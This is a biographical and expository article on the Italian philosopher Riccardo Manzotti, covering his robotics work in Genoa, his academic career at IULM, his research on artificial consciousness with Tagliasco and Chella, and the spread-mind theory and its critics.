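# Riccardo Manzotti: career and work, from robotics in Genoa to philosophy at IULM Milan

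## Education and academic posts

Riccardo Manzotti (born in Parma, 1969) is an Italian philosopher of mind and full professor of theoretical philosophy at IULM, a private university in Milan. He trained as an electronic engineer and earned a doctorate in robotics at the University of Genoa, then taught psychology for more than a decade before taking a post in philosophy. General readers know him mainly for *The Spread Mind*, a book on consciousness, and for a series of published conversations with the English novelist Tim Parks.

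Throughout his career, Manzotti has asked how a physical thing can have experience. In *Riccardo Manzotti*, a short biography on his website, he traces the question to his years in robotics and AI, when he began to wonder how matter could experience the world around it. In *Mind-Object Identity*, the current version of the site, he says more bluntly that his theory came "from the failure to design a machine that could see". These are recollections, and accounts written in hindsight tend to make a career look tidier than it was. His first research stay, in 1993, was about machine vision, which supports part of his account.

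"Consciousness" here means phenomenal experience, or what it is like to see, feel or hear something. Most neuroscientists look for it in the brain. Externalists hold that the mind depends on, or consists of, things and processes outside the nervous system as well as inside it. When someone adds up a long column of figures with pencil and paper, an internalist will say that the thinking happens in the head and the paper only helps, while an externalist may count the marks on the paper as part of the thinking.

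Manzotti's own view, called the spread mind or mind-object identity, goes much further than that. In the journal paper *Mind-Object Identity*, Manzotti (2019) writes that "One's experience of an object is identical with the object itself". When a woman sees an apple, the apple is red, round and shiny but nothing in her brain is, so he concludes that the apple is her experience. The philosophers Marvan and Polák (2022), who defend the rival view that experience is a brain process, give a similar summary in *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*. They say his theory makes experiences identical with external objects and so spreads the mind through the world.

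In engineering, artificial consciousness, or machine consciousness, is research into whether and how a built system could have experience. Researchers in this field need not believe in digital consciousness, the narrower idea that consciousness could arise from, or be stored as, information in a computer.

### Engineering, robotics and a second degree

Almost all the dates of Manzotti's career come from his own *CV*, another page of his website. He keeps the list by hand and it contains errors (one lecture in Zurich is dated to month 20 of 2003), but nobody else has published anything as complete. In 1988 he finished secondary school with full marks at the Liceo Fermi in Borgo Val di Taro, in the province of Parma. He received a degree in electronic engineering from the University of Genoa in 1994, also with the top mark, 110 out of 110 with honours.

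From August 1993 to April 1994, around the end of that degree, he was at Trinity College Dublin on a project called "From coarse to fine granularity: a parallel approach to computer vision". It was part of COMETT, a European Community programme for training in technology. Computer vision is the attempt to make a program identify objects and their positions from an image. In a parallel approach, many processors share the work, and granularity is the size of each one's share. Processors with large shares work mostly alone, but they have to exchange results constantly when the shares are small. Manzotti lists no results from Dublin, so the title is the main clue to what he did there.

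Manzotti received a master's with honours in 1996 from MIP, the business school of the Polytechnic of Milan. He then returned to Genoa for a doctorate in robotics, which he dates to 2000 in his CV. That same year he became a research associate at DIST, the university's department of informatics, systems and telematics. He did postdoctoral research on artificial vision and AI at Genoa's LIRA-Lab, according to EMPAC's *Riccardo Manzotti*, an announcement of a later talk at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's performing arts centre. The lab belonged to DIST, so this was probably the same job. During this period he also worked on his robotics projects and with the Genoa professor Vincenzo Tagliasco.

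Manzotti earned a second degree from Genoa, in philosophy, in 2004, again with top marks. By then he had been lecturing on philosophical subjects for at least two years. He lists a talk in Paris in March 2002 on intentionality, the way mental states are about something, and one at University College London's Institute of Neurology in June 2004 on representation and conscious perception. Scientists hosted both talks. The degree seems more like a formal qualification for work he was already doing than a change of direction.

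### Chicago, 2003

Manzotti made the first of two research stays in the United States before his philosophy degree. From September to November 2003 he held a grant from CNR, Italy's national research council, and NATO at the Motor Learning and Biorobotics Laboratory of Northwestern University in Chicago. Motor learning is how a nervous system acquires new movements, and biorobotics uses robots to study how living bodies move and sense. The laboratory was a natural fit for a roboticist, but it is unclear what he did there. The only Chicago output listed in his CV is a lecture about consciousness, "The mind and the rainbow", which he gave at the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago in December.

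The lecture falls just after the grant period, so he either stayed on or came back. He must also have travelled during the three months, since he lists a talk in Birmingham in September and a plenary lecture in São Paulo in October. EMPAC includes Northwestern among the places where he "held positions", which overstates a grant for one autumn.

### IULM and the Italian ranks

IULM hired Manzotti in 2004 as assistant professor of psychology. He became associate professor in 2017 and full professor in 2022, both in theoretical philosophy. Academic careers progress differently in Italy than in the United States, so thirteen years as an assistant professor need not mean that his career had stalled.

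The lowest of the three main ranks in Italian universities is the *ricercatore*, literally "researcher". Universities usually translate this as "assistant professor", as Vita-Salute San Raffaele University does in *Ariano Raffaele*, a profile of a historian of philosophy. The post is now fixed-term, but before a reform in 2010 it was normally permanent, and someone who entered in 2004 could stay in it indefinitely. The next rank is associate professor, or second-tier professor, and the highest is *professore ordinario*, the full or first-tier professor.

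A candidate for promotion first obtains a national qualification for the tier, and then a university has to call that person to a post. Both steps are specific to a discipline, and the state defines disciplines narrowly. Redaelli's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second-tier qualification in theoretical philosophy in January 2020 and a separate one in moral philosophy two years later. For the second step, Panattoni's *Curriculum dell'attività scientifica e didattica* records that Verona called him to a first-tier chair of moral philosophy in 2010 and that he took it up in January 2011.

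Manzotti's appointment in 2017 moved him from psychology to philosophy and changed his rank. He presumably had to satisfy assessors in theoretical philosophy, the Italian field that covers metaphysics, knowledge and mind, because if two branches of philosophy need separate qualifications, a record in psychology would not be enough. His IULM University staff profile, *Riccardo Manzotti*, shows that he taught the psychology of artistic perception to master's students of arts and heritage from 2010/11 to 2012/13, and the psychology of audiovisual communication to undergraduates in media and advertising in 2015/16 and 2016/17. An earlier profile, Metanexus' *Riccardo Manzotti*, mentions the psychology of art. All of these subjects concern what happens when people look at pictures or films, which is fairly close to his earlier work trying to build machines that could see.

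Manzotti also continued to work on robotics. *A Cognitive Architecture Based on an Amygdala-Thalamo-Cortical Model for Developing New Goals* (Burrafato and Florio, 2012), a degree thesis on humanoid robots from the Polytechnic of Milan, names him as a co-supervisor under Giuseppina Gini. The thesis is useful evidence of his role because it comes from another university and he was not involved in writing its title page. In *Intentional change, intrinsic motivations, and goal generation*, Manzotti and Moderato (2014) connected other researchers' proposal for a science of intentional change with work on how machines learn and form goals.

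*Latest News* (2018), from Manzotti's publisher OR Books, quotes an Irish Times article about a conference on art and neuroscience held almost a decade earlier at the Milan university where Parks teaches. Speaking from the floor, Manzotti tore apart the theory of the keynote guest, a "professor of neuroesthetics". The newspaper introduces him as a specialist in robotics and psychology, with no mention of philosophy.

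### MIT, and two posts missing from the CV

In 2014 Manzotti was a visiting scholar in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy under the Fulbright programme, the US government's academic exchange scheme. No entry in a Fulbright directory has been found, but this stay is better supported than the others because an outside institution, EMPAC, described him at the time as "currently" a Fulbright scholar at MIT, though the wording probably came from Manzotti himself.

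The length of his stay at MIT is less clear. Manzotti's CV gives only "2014" for MIT, but his list of talks dates the EMPAC event to 2015. Either the visit ran into 2015 or EMPAC used a biography some months old.

Manzotti writes that he presented the spread-mind theory at MIT in 2014. His list of talks includes one there that year, "Hallucinations as perception of spatio-temporally gerrymandered objects", whose subject fits the theory. Hallucination is the obvious difficulty for the view that an experience is the object experienced, since no object seems to be present. The title suggests his answer, that the person perceives something real whose parts are scattered across space and time, like the pieces of a gerrymandered electoral district. He had already lectured on externalist approaches to consciousness in Rome and Zurich in early 2007, and by the time of the Troy talk, EMPAC wrote that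 much of his research had focused on the "Spread Mind". His MIT talk was probably about the strict identity of experience and object more than the general idea of a mind outside the head.

Biographical notes mention two other foreign posts that are not in the CV. EMPAC mentions a position at KAIST, the science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea, but gives no date. OR Books writes on an author page that Manzotti "is now visiting professor at UAEU", the United Arab Emirates University. That page must date from 2017 or later, because it treats his 2017 conversations with Parks as finished.

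There is little evidence for the Emirates post. Manzotti leaves it out of both his biography and his CV, IULM does not mention it, and no UAEU page that names him has surfaced. IULM lists no courses for him in 2017/18, so he could have been abroad then, but it also lists none for 2013/14 or 2014/15, which makes the gap weak evidence. A publisher is unlikely to have invented the detail. A short visit, or an appointment that came to little, would explain why the publisher's note mentions the post and the other sources do not, but it remains unconfirmed until a date or a department is found.

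### Where the biographies disagree

Most of the conflicts are small, and few outside records exist to settle them. Manzotti wrote the CV himself, and IULM University states on his profile that he alone is responsible for its accuracy. The course lists on the same page are perhaps more reliable, since a university has its own reasons to track who teaches what. The journal record of the 2019 paper also lists his IULM affiliation.

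Manzotti dates his doctorate to 2000 in his CV but to 2001 in his biography. Metanexus also gives 2001, though its profile very likely drew on information from him. No catalogue entry for the thesis has been found. Italian candidates often finish the doctoral course one year and defend the thesis the next, so both dates could be correct, but this is a guess.

Manzotti's first degree is better described as electronic engineering, because he gives that as the formal title in his CV, with the university, year and mark. EMPAC, Metanexus and a contributor's note in The New York Review of Books, *Riccardo Manzotti* (2017), call it computer science, an understandable shorthand given his later work in vision and AI. The Consciousness Podcast lists his background as electrical engineering, robotics and computer science.

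OR Books' *Riccardo Manzotti*, a different author page from the one with the Emirates post, wrongly lists him as a professor of psychology at the University of Milan, a public university separate from IULM. The literary agency 2 Seas Agency makes the same mistake in almost the same words on its page *Manzotti, Riccardo*, so that page does not count as independent evidence. Both pages also credit him with more than 50 scientific papers, while EMPAC gave the figure as more than 100.

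Sources differ on when Manzotti moved from psychology to philosophy. In his biography he writes that he was a psychologist from 2004 to 2015 and a full-time philosopher afterwards. But he taught psychology at IULM through 2016/17, and his appointment in theoretical philosophy came only in 2017, which is the date to use for the post. In November 2017 The New York Review of Books still described him as a teacher of the psychology of perception, perhaps from an old note. The 2015 date is probably when he began to think of himself as a philosopher, soon after his time at MIT.

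## Research on robots and artificial consciousness

### Vincenzo Tagliasco and *Coscienza e realtà*

Vincenzo Tagliasco, a bioengineer at the University of Genoa, was Manzotti's main collaborator in his early years. The university's list of his publications, *TAGLIASCO, VINCENZO*, starts in 1973 with a study of how monkeys recover eye and head coordination after losing the balance organs of both ears. Tagliasco later worked on an electronic writing aid for people with motor disabilities, on robot arms and on a model of peripheral vision. Two entries, from 1990 and 1992, appear to be patents for a light sensor laid out like a retina.

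In *Il robot emozionato*, an essay on a book by the Palermo roboticist Antonio Chella, Manzotti (2026) writes that the Italian tradition behind Chella's work began with Tagliasco in the 1980s. None of Tagliasco's titles from that decade on the Genoa list mentions consciousness. The list is incomplete (it omits everything he wrote with Manzotti), but Manzotti probably means a way of working more than a subject. Manzotti sums up Chella's approach as building in order to understand, which describes Tagliasco's robotics well.

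Il Mulino published Manzotti and Tagliasco's first book, *Coscienza e realtà* ("Consciousness and reality"), in 2001. Its subtitle describes it as a theory of consciousness "for builders and scholars of minds and brains". According to its catalogue description, the book proposes an "enlarged mind" that extends to include whatever it experiences, and offers the theory for both human and artificial beings.

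This is a form of externalism, in which a lamp belongs to the mind that sees it. If brains produce experience internally, an engineer has to find the feature of brains that does so and copy it. But if the mind includes the lamp, the engineer instead has to get the relation between machine and lamp right, and it is no longer obvious that the machine must be made of living tissue. It is hard to say which relation is the right one, since a security camera pointed at a lamp also has a physical connection to it.

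### Pointing two cameras at one object

Manzotti's engineering from the same year was much more conventional. *Disparity Estimation on Log-Polar Images and Vergence Control* (2001), which he wrote with Gasteratos, Giorgio Metta and Giulio Sandini, describes a way for a robot with two cameras to aim both at the same object. Sandini had been publishing with Tagliasco since 1977.

People turn their eyes inward to look at a near object and relax them again for a distant one. This movement is called vergence. A robot with two cameras can work out how far away an object is from the distance between the cameras and the angle at which their lines of sight meet, but only if both cameras are aimed at the object. If the cameras are 20 centimetres apart, the angle is about 11 degrees for an object one metre straight ahead and about 23 degrees for one at half a metre.

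When a robot's two cameras are not both aimed at an object, the object appears in different places in the left and right images. The robot has to turn this difference, called disparity, into a command to its motors. Earlier methods either measured how well the two images matched or estimated the disparity in some other way. Manzotti and his co-authors computed one disparity value from the whole image, so the robot could move its cameras without first picking the object out of its surroundings, which is a hard problem in itself.

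They used retina-like sensors, which pack their light-sensitive elements densely in the middle and spread them out towards the edge. *Anthropomorphic Visual Sensors*, a survey by Berton, Sandini and Metta from the same Genoa laboratory, explains that an ordinary camera has the same resolution everywhere, whereas a biological eye does not. The computer stores each point by its angle around the centre and the logarithm of its distance from the centre, which is why engineers call the image "log-polar". The middle of the view takes up a large share of such an image. This is probably why a measure over the whole image works without anyone marking out the target, as the object of interest is usually near the middle and counts for most of the total.

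The robot repeatedly takes two images, computes the disparity value and turns the cameras to reduce it. In experiments on a real robot, the method gave a precise and linear estimate of the vergence error. Because the signal doubles when the error doubles, the controller can use it to set how far the cameras turn. Average brightness did not affect the estimate, and neither did the target's size, shape or direction of motion. The method was designed to need little enough computation to run while the robot moved, and was not offered as an accurate way to measure a scene.

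Engineers have since looked for ways to let robots learn this skill. *Autonomous learning of disparity vergence behavior through distributed coding and population reward* describes a robot head from 2015 that learns it through reward. The 2001 method is now dated, but it helps explain Manzotti's later remark that his theory came from failing to design a machine that could see. The 2001 machine worked as intended. The failure, if there was one, was that a robot can keep both cameras on a ball without having any experience of seeing it.

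### How a robot acquires a new goal

Manzotti's next robot paper, *From behaviour-based robots to motivation-based robots* (Manzotti and Tagliasco, 2005), is closer to his philosophy. It starts from the entertainment robots then on sale to families, such as Sony's robot dog Aibo. Unlike a factory robot, a family's robot toy has no fixed task, and its owners expect it to develop likes and habits.

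A behaviour-based robot adapts its actions to its surroundings, but its designer has fixed its goals. It may learn a better route to its charger, for example, but its goal is still to recharge. Manzotti and Tagliasco proposed a robot with two layers, phylogenetic and ontogenetic. The robot starts with the phylogenetic layer, much as an animal inherits traits from its species, and develops the ontogenetic layer during its life. They built a tentative version for one experimental set-up and reported that a new motivation arose from the robot's interaction with its environment.

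Later work at the Polytechnic of Milan shows in detail how this can happen. Burrafato and Florio, the students whose 2012 thesis Manzotti co-supervised, gave their architecture a "phylogenetic module" of innate instincts. Their main supervisor, Giuseppina Gini, developed the design further with two colleagues. Manzotti is not an author of that version. It has the same problem as the 2005 robot, but its details should not be attributed to that robot.

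In *From learning to new goal generation in a bioinspired robotic setup* (2016), Franchi, Mutti and Gini gave their robot an instinct for strongly coloured figures. The robot reduces each camera image to a short list of numbers and compares the list with the categories it has stored. If the image is close to an existing category, the robot adds it to that category. Otherwise it starts a new one, up to a limit of 128. The robot only does this for images that excite an instinct or an existing goal strongly enough, so it would categorise a red star but not a grey table.

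Each category has a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, which starts low and measures how far the category has become a goal. At every cycle the robot computes *y*, how strongly the present image activates the category, and updates the weight:

new *w* = *w* + η(*y* − *wy*²)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. With η at 0.1 and a perfect match (*y* = 1), the weight rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.27 over the first three cycles, and reaches about 0.65 after ten. The robot also computes a goal signal, the largest value of *y* times *w* among all its categories. Its motor system searches for movements that satisfy its instincts and acquired goals.

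Now someone shows the robot a grey star. The instinct does not respond, because the star has no colour. But if the category has captured the shape, the goal signal is about 0.65 and the robot is drawn to the star anyway. It does not lose interest once stars stop being colourful, because with *w* and *y* both between 0 and 1 the formula can never lower a weight. A robot that had only learned to treat stars as a means to colour should lose interest, so the star has become something this robot pursues for its own sake, at least in the functional sense.

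Franchi and colleagues ran one experiment in which a robot learned to pick out a particular shape in this way, and another in which the small humanoid robot NAO explored new arm movements to satisfy its instincts. The designers chose the instincts, the threshold and the learning rule in both experiments, but they did not specify the goals the robots acquired. Whether those goals count as the robots' own depends partly on what "own" means, and people also start with drives they did not choose.

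Roboticists are still working on how robots can develop their own goals. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) describes an architecture in which a robot starts with general needs and drives and gradually aligns them with the specific goals it discovers in each new setting.

### The ministry grant and ADAPT

Two public grants paid for research on consciousness in robots during these years. In April 2002 Manzotti won a grant from the Italian research ministry's scheme for young researchers to design and carry out an experiment "to measure conscious behaviors in a robot". Behaviour can be measured from outside, but nobody had an agreed way to measure experience. His CV lists the award but no outcome. The 2005 experiment on motivation falls in the right period, but nothing connects it to the grant, and finding a new motivation in a robot is not the same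 as measuring conscious behaviour.

The European project ADAPT (Artificial Development Approach to Presence Technologies) was larger and produced more. It ran from September 2002 to September 2005 under a Commission programme on "presence", the sense of being in a place. Manzotti lists himself as its main proposer and a "key person", while Metta, his co-author on the vergence paper, was the coordinator. Both can be true, because the person who drafts a proposal often does not run the project.

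According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, ADAPT set out to study how the perception of self in an environment emerges in early childhood, and to reproduce some of that development in a machine. Part of the team tested infants aged 6 to 18 months, observing how they behaved with their mothers, strangers and objects. From this the researchers developed what they called a "process" model of consciousness. The model puts action first and perception last, reversing the usual textbook order of perception, cognition and action. For example, a baby who reaches for a toy and misses learns that it is far away. If the baby gets hold of the toy, the baby learns more by shaking and tasting it. All of this contributes to what the baby then perceives.

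CORDIS's *BabyBot takes first steps* reports that on this model objects "are not real physical objects as such" but parts of a process of perception. This idea is odd for a robotics project and sounds like Manzotti's. He had lectured in Paris on a "process based approach" to intentionality two months before the proposal, so he probably brought the idea to the project.

The team tried the model on BabyBot, a robot shaped like the upper body of a two-year-old. In one experiment it could touch an object, and in the other it could grasp one. BabyBot learned to separate objects from their background by interacting with them. This is hard to do from a still picture, where a cup and the table under it may have the same colour, but when a robot pushes the cup, only the cup moves. The project also produced a robotic hand, which CORDIS's *Artificial Development Approach to Presence Technologies* describes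 as having 16 joints but only six independently controlled movements. Springs between the joints let the fingers settle around whatever the hand held.

ADAPT's published results concern seeing and grasping. Metta said of the model of consciousness itself, "It's not validated. It's a starting point to understand the problem". BabyBot's success supports the claim that acting helps a machine to perceive, but the result would have been the same whether or not the robot had any sense of presence.

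### Antonio Chella, the Agrigento workshop and the manifesto

Manzotti's other main partner was Antonio Chella, now full professor of AI and robotics at Palermo. The two organised a workshop on artificial consciousness in Agrigento, Sicily, on 23 and 24 November 2005. The announcement, Conscious Robots' *International Workshop on Artificial Consciousness* (2007), contrasts the mechanical skill of humanoids such as Honda's ASIMO with their poor perception and cognition. The organisers thought that robots working among people would need a better awareness of their surroundings.

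The speakers disagreed about what they were looking for. In *Mental Robotics*, the slides for his talk, Parisi called "What is consciousness?" the wrong question and said philosophers ask it because there happens to be a word for it. Piero Morasso, who had worked with Tagliasco since the monkey studies, spoke about touch and sex. He gave his talk in the archbishop's palace, with the archbishop present.

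Outsiders judged the enterprise mostly by the book that followed, Chella and Manzotti's *Artificial Consciousness* (2007), which Imprint Academic published with extended versions of the workshop papers. *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008) reviewed it chapter by chapter. The reviewers criticized the book, though some had also contributed to it. Chella's chapter presented Cicerobot, a museum guide with what he called a "conscious perception loop". The reviewer saw no reason to add the word "conscious", and said that first-year students' Lego robots already met Chella's description of the new generation of robots.

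Tagliasco's own chapter would have partly supported Chella. He defined an artificial conscious being as one that appears to be conscious because it behaves as a conscious human does, and he thought that building things would clear up ambiguities that argument could not. Manzotti wanted more than the appearance of consciousness. *Artificial Consciousness* (Chella and Manzotti, 2011), a survey written a few years later, discusses the distinction between weak artificial consciousness, in which a machine acts as if it were conscious, and the strong kind, in which it has real feelings. Chella and Manzotti doubt that the two can be kept apart. They ask why natural selection did not give animals the advantages of consciousness without experience, if it could have done so. They list Manzotti among those who hold that a conscious machine must have phenomenal experience.

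The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because experience might be a by-product of how brains happen to work, in which case engineers could get the same abilities by other means. But the chapter acknowledges that a model of consciousness ready for implementation "is still to be conceived". It also makes much the same complaint as the one about Cicerobot, that some researchers put labels such as "emotional module" on the boxes of their diagrams without justifying them.

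Manzotti wrote in May 2026 that he and Chella had shared a first manifesto on machine consciousness "a quarter of a century ago". He most likely meant *Machine consciousness: A manifesto for robotics*, which they published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in 2009. That was only 17 years earlier, so he may have been rounding up or thinking of 2001, the year of *Coscienza e realtà*, or there could be an earlier joint text. The 2009 manifesto presents machine consciousness as both a technical challenge and a new approach to theoretical problems. The abstract in IULM's record, under Manzotti's name, also lists the field's "main drawbacks" among the topics covered, but the Palermo version does not mention them.

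Chella and Manzotti remained associates but continued to disagree. In the programme for *Artificial Consciousness*, a workshop at the 2020 Science of Consciousness conference in Tucson, Chella defends the view that artificial consciousness is a computational and robotics problem, and Manzotti replies that it is not just that.

### *L'esperienza* and its critics

Manzotti and Tagliasco set out their philosophical position for Italian readers in *L'esperienza* ("Experience", 2008), subtitled "why neurons do not explain everything". *Coscienza e realtà* had described the mind as extending to include its objects, but *L'esperienza* treats the object and the experience as the same process.

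A rainbow is a good example, and Manzotti had used it in the title of his 2003 lecture in Chicago. Sunlight falls on drops of water, and an arch appears only where an eye or a camera is at the right angle to them. There is no coloured arch in the sky independent of observers, and there is none in the observer's head either. On the process view, the rainbow is the whole chain of events from the sunlight to its effects in the observer, and "object" and "experience" are two names for that chain. Manzotti and Tagliasco hold that the same is true of ordinary things such as lamps, which is much harder to accept because a lamp seems to stay where it is when everyone leaves the room.

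The Italian writer Astro Calisi and others have criticized the view. A 2008 review of the Agrigento volume also raises objections to it, in response to Manzotti's own chapter, which presents the same position. Manzotti writes in the chapter that once people stop believing in things that exist autonomously, "experience is identical with those processes that make up our behavioural story", and the traditional problems of consciousness vanish. The reviewer, probably the American philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, whose work the passage cites, replied that "Philosophy doesn't work by legislation, but rather by argumentation", and that nobody could settle the debate about God by asking everyone to drop the belief that God exists. He also thought that the view refuted itself, because if there are no autonomous things, no determinate person called Manzotti could have written the chapter.

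The second objection is easier to answer. Manzotti denies that things exist apart from the processes they take part in, which is different from denying that they exist. A storm is a process, and it can destroy a building. Likewise, a person could be a process and still write a chapter, though it would be harder to say where one such process ends and another begins.

In their 2011 chapter, Chella and Manzotti question neuroscientists' common assumption that brain activity is sufficient for experience. They accept that it may be necessary, but say that nobody has shown it to be sufficient. They also consider the strongest reply, that the brain might need a world to develop in but then produce experience unaided. Muscles, for example, need gravity and exercise to develop, yet a grown muscle produces force by itself, and the immune system needs contact with chickenpox only once to go on making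 antibodies. They answer that this is possible for the brain too, but that nobody has demonstrated it.

That is a fair reason to keep looking outside the head, but it does not show that experience is a process running from the object to the brain, because failing to prove one theory does not support a particular rival. The security camera also remains a problem for the process view. Manzotti's phrase about a "behavioural story" suggests that only processes that shape an agent's later behaviour would count as experience. This would explain why he and Tagliasco cared about robots whose motivations come from their surroundings, but it leaves open how much a process must shape behaviour to count.

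Manzotti later dropped the process from the identity and kept the object. *Oltre il processo* ("Beyond the process"; Manzotti, 2026) is about this change, judging by its title. It argues for a "critical existentialism" based on a new account of what it is to exist. The accompanying biographical note lists visiting professorships at KAIST and the United Arab Emirates University, the two posts missing from his CV, but gives no dates.

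## The spread-mind theory in books and papers

Manzotti dropped the process from his theory because he came to think it added nothing. In an Italian book chapter, *The Spread Mind*, he argues that a process is always the cause or the effect under another name, and that people observe only objects. His main statement of the resulting theory is a 304-page book, also called *The Spread Mind* (Manzotti, 2017), published by OR Books in New York.

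*The Spread Mind* came out in 2017, though some sources give 2018. IULM's catalogue dates it to November 2017, and a contributor's note in The New York Review of Books from the same month says it "has just been published". Manzotti gives 2018 in his biography but 2017 in *Books*, the list on his website. The later date probably comes from the book trade, since NetGalley dates the book to 23 January 2018. His *Consciousness and Object* also came out in 2017, from the academic publisher John Benjamins.

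### Seeing an apple

On the usual account, light bounces off a red apple and enters the eye, and the brain builds a representation of the apple from the resulting signals. The redness exists only in the brain. In their second published conversation, Manzotti and Parks trace this idea to Galileo and also find it in the work of the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who describes the world outside the head as colourless and silent.

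Manzotti argues that nothing in a brain is red or round. The standard reply is that a representation need not resemble what it represents, just as the word "fire" does not burn. He accepts this about words, but says that they have meaning only because people have agreed on one, and nobody inside the skull reads the neurons. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks of the brain as a page of symbols, but it is weaker against philosophers who think a brain state can represent an apple because of how apples cause it and what it makes the body do, with no reader involved.

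Manzotti identifies the experience of an apple with the apple that exists relative to the perceiver's body. "Relative" has the same sense here as in physics. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the platform, and both speeds exist outside anyone's mind. Manzotti extends this to every property that people experience. If someone stares at a bright red patch for 30 seconds and then looks at a grey one, the grey patch looks blue-green. Manzotti says that the patch is blue-green relative to eyes with tired red receptors and grey relative to rested eyes, and that neither is its true colour, whereas most people would call the blue-green an illusion.

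Manzotti compares the body to a dam. The lake behind a dam would not exist without the dam, but it is made of water and lies outside the dam. In the same way, the apple exists as a red, round thing because of the body, but it is still on the table.

This has an odd consequence, which Manzotti and Parks discuss in *Consciousness*, their twelfth conversation. When everyone leaves the kitchen, something still weighs on the table and reflects light, but Manzotti says there is no apple. Parks suspects him of idealism, the view that things exist only for minds. Manzotti replies that the atoms remain, in relation to the table and the air, and that the apple needs a body, which is as physical as a table. So the charge of idealism fails, but the theory is still hard to accept. Manzotti holds that a ruby on a distant planet with no observers has no colour, but that if someone on Earth later sees it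 through a telescope, it was red when the light left it. He denies that anything travels back in time, because on his view a property stays undefined until it has had its effect. Even so, a stone's colour in the remote past would depend on whether anyone looks at it today.

### Blue, musk and pain

Marvan and Polák give the most detailed scholarly criticism, in reply to a 2021 article by Manzotti. They argue that if experiences are external objects, similar experiences should correspond to physically similar objects, but often they do not. Blue surfaces reflect light much as green ones do and quite differently from purple ones, yet blue looks more like purple. Musks smell alike although their molecules differ widely. In each case, the pattern of brain activity predicts the similarity better than the object does. They also cite a pain study in which highly sensitive people and a control group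 received identical stimuli. The two groups differed only in the response of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Manzotti could answer that Marvan and Polák compare experiences with properties that instruments measure, such as reflectance, whereas he identifies experiences with properties that exist relative to a body. If a human brain responds similarly to blue and purple things, then those things are similar relative to that brain. None of the experiments rules this out. But this answer weakens his original argument that the apple has the redness and the brain does not. If the redness depends on how the brain responds to the apple, a scientist who wants to predict what someone will see still has to study the brain.

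Pain is harder for Manzotti to explain, because it is unclear which object a pain would be. In the eighth conversation with Parks, he says that in a stomach-ache one part of the body is perceiving another. This explains the pain of an overfull stomach better than it explains why two people feel different amounts of pain from the same stimulus. In *I Me Mind*, published in Bookforum, the poet Michael Robbins extends the objection to sorrow, boredom and joy. He reports that the book discusses feelings only briefly, and that it suggests the object in such cases is one's own body.

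*The Chimeric Self*, a 2019 journal paper, bases its account of the self on the spread-mind theory. The Morning Star's *Innovative thoughts on thinking about thinking* calls the book "a tricky read" even for people who know some neuroscience.

### Dreams and hallucinations

In Manzotti's theory, the experience of an apple is an apple, so even a dream of an apple must involve a real one. If someone ate the last apple yesterday and dreams of an apple tonight, Manzotti says the apple in the dream is the one they ate.

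Manzotti starts from the fact that all perception is delayed. Light takes about a second to arrive from the moon and eight minutes from the sun. A star may have disappeared before its light gets here, yet people still say they see it. He concludes that whatever is now affecting a person's body is present to that person, however long ago it happened, because no law of physics sets a maximum delay. On this view, dreams, memories and hallucinations are perception with a longer delay and an unusual route.

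Manzotti explains experiences of things that never existed as recombinations of things that did. If someone sees a pink building one day, an elephant the next and a bird the following week, the three may together affect that person's sleeping brain a year later and produce a dream of a flying pink elephant. In Manzotti's view, the dream is a real object whose parts are spread over the week in which the person saw them.

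Manzotti's evidence is that people seem unable to dream or hallucinate basic elements they have never encountered. People blind from birth report no colours in their dreams. Electrical stimulation of the brain brings back pieces of a patient's past in new combinations, as do the hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome, which affects people who have lost sight. He says a hallucination containing a basic element the person had never encountered would refute his theory.

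Starlight is an imperfect comparison, because light from a dead star is still arriving and a camera could record it, whereas nothing from yesterday's apple reaches the sleeper. The apple changed the brain, and the dream depends on that change. If a surgeon could make the same change in someone who had never come across an apple, most neuroscientists would expect the same dream, while Manzotti would have to expect no dream of an apple. Nobody can do this experiment, and he is right that nobody has kept a brain alive in a vat from birth, so the question is open. The two sides disagree about what the brain can do by itself, and the length of the delay between seeing the apple and dreaming of it does not settle that.

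The elephant is a bigger problem because, although the pink, the elephant and the bird were all real, the elephant was never pink. Manzotti says that a face is also a set of separate things (eyes, nose, mouth) until a brain responds to them together. But the eyes and nose are already next to each other on somebody's head, whereas only the brain combines the pink with the elephant. The usual account says that brains arrange material in just this way.

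The evidence does not favour him over his opponents either. People blind from birth might dream without colour because the brain needs early input to develop colour vision. His proposed test is also less risky for his theory than it sounds. He cites a 1983 paper by Crane and Piantanida on seeing reddish green and yellowish blue, colours that people do not normally see, and replies that the apparatus in such experiments may have let the body pick out a new physical property. He could use the same reply to explain away many of the results that ought to count against him. His answer on dreams is consistent with the rest of the theory but gives no independent reason to believe it.

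Robbins raises another difficult case, the phantom limbs that many amputees feel. Manzotti writes in the book that the syndrome rests on "an extremely limited number of cases", while the neuroscientist Michael Graziano says 90 percent of amputees experience it. Amputees should not be much of a problem for Manzotti's theory, since the lost limb once existed and could count as a past object. People who feel a limb they were born without would be harder to explain, and he may have been thinking of them when he described the cases as so limited.

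### Fifteen conversations with Tim Parks

Parks has done more than anyone else to bring the theory to general readers. According to Robbins, he also suggested the name "spread mind". Before the present theory, an article in The New York Review of Books used the name for the view that consciousness is a shared process.

According to OR Books' *Dialogues on Consciousness*, Parks and Manzotti had been talking about consciousness for years when Parks proposed a series of short, focused dialogues. He edited fifteen of them, which The New York Review of Books published online in 2017. The book version's publication date is unclear, as with *The Spread Mind*. CounterPunch reviewed it in *Consciousness* on 1 November 2019, but The Portobello Bookshop's *Dialogues on Consciousness* gives 30 January 2020, presumably again the date of its release to shops.

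Parks mostly speaks for common sense. In the eighth conversation he says that in a dark, silent room he feels more himself than ever, which would be strange if he were the world he experiences. Manzotti answers that in such a room a person experiences darkness, breathing, perhaps a heartbeat, and then things from the past. He says that Homer and F. Scott Fitzgerald had the same kinds of cells, but their minds differed because Homer lived among chariots and spears and Fitzgerald among fast cars and cocktails. Parks then asks how he can choose between looking at Manzotti's face and looking at the wall, unless he is something separate from both. Manzotti leaves that question for the next conversation.

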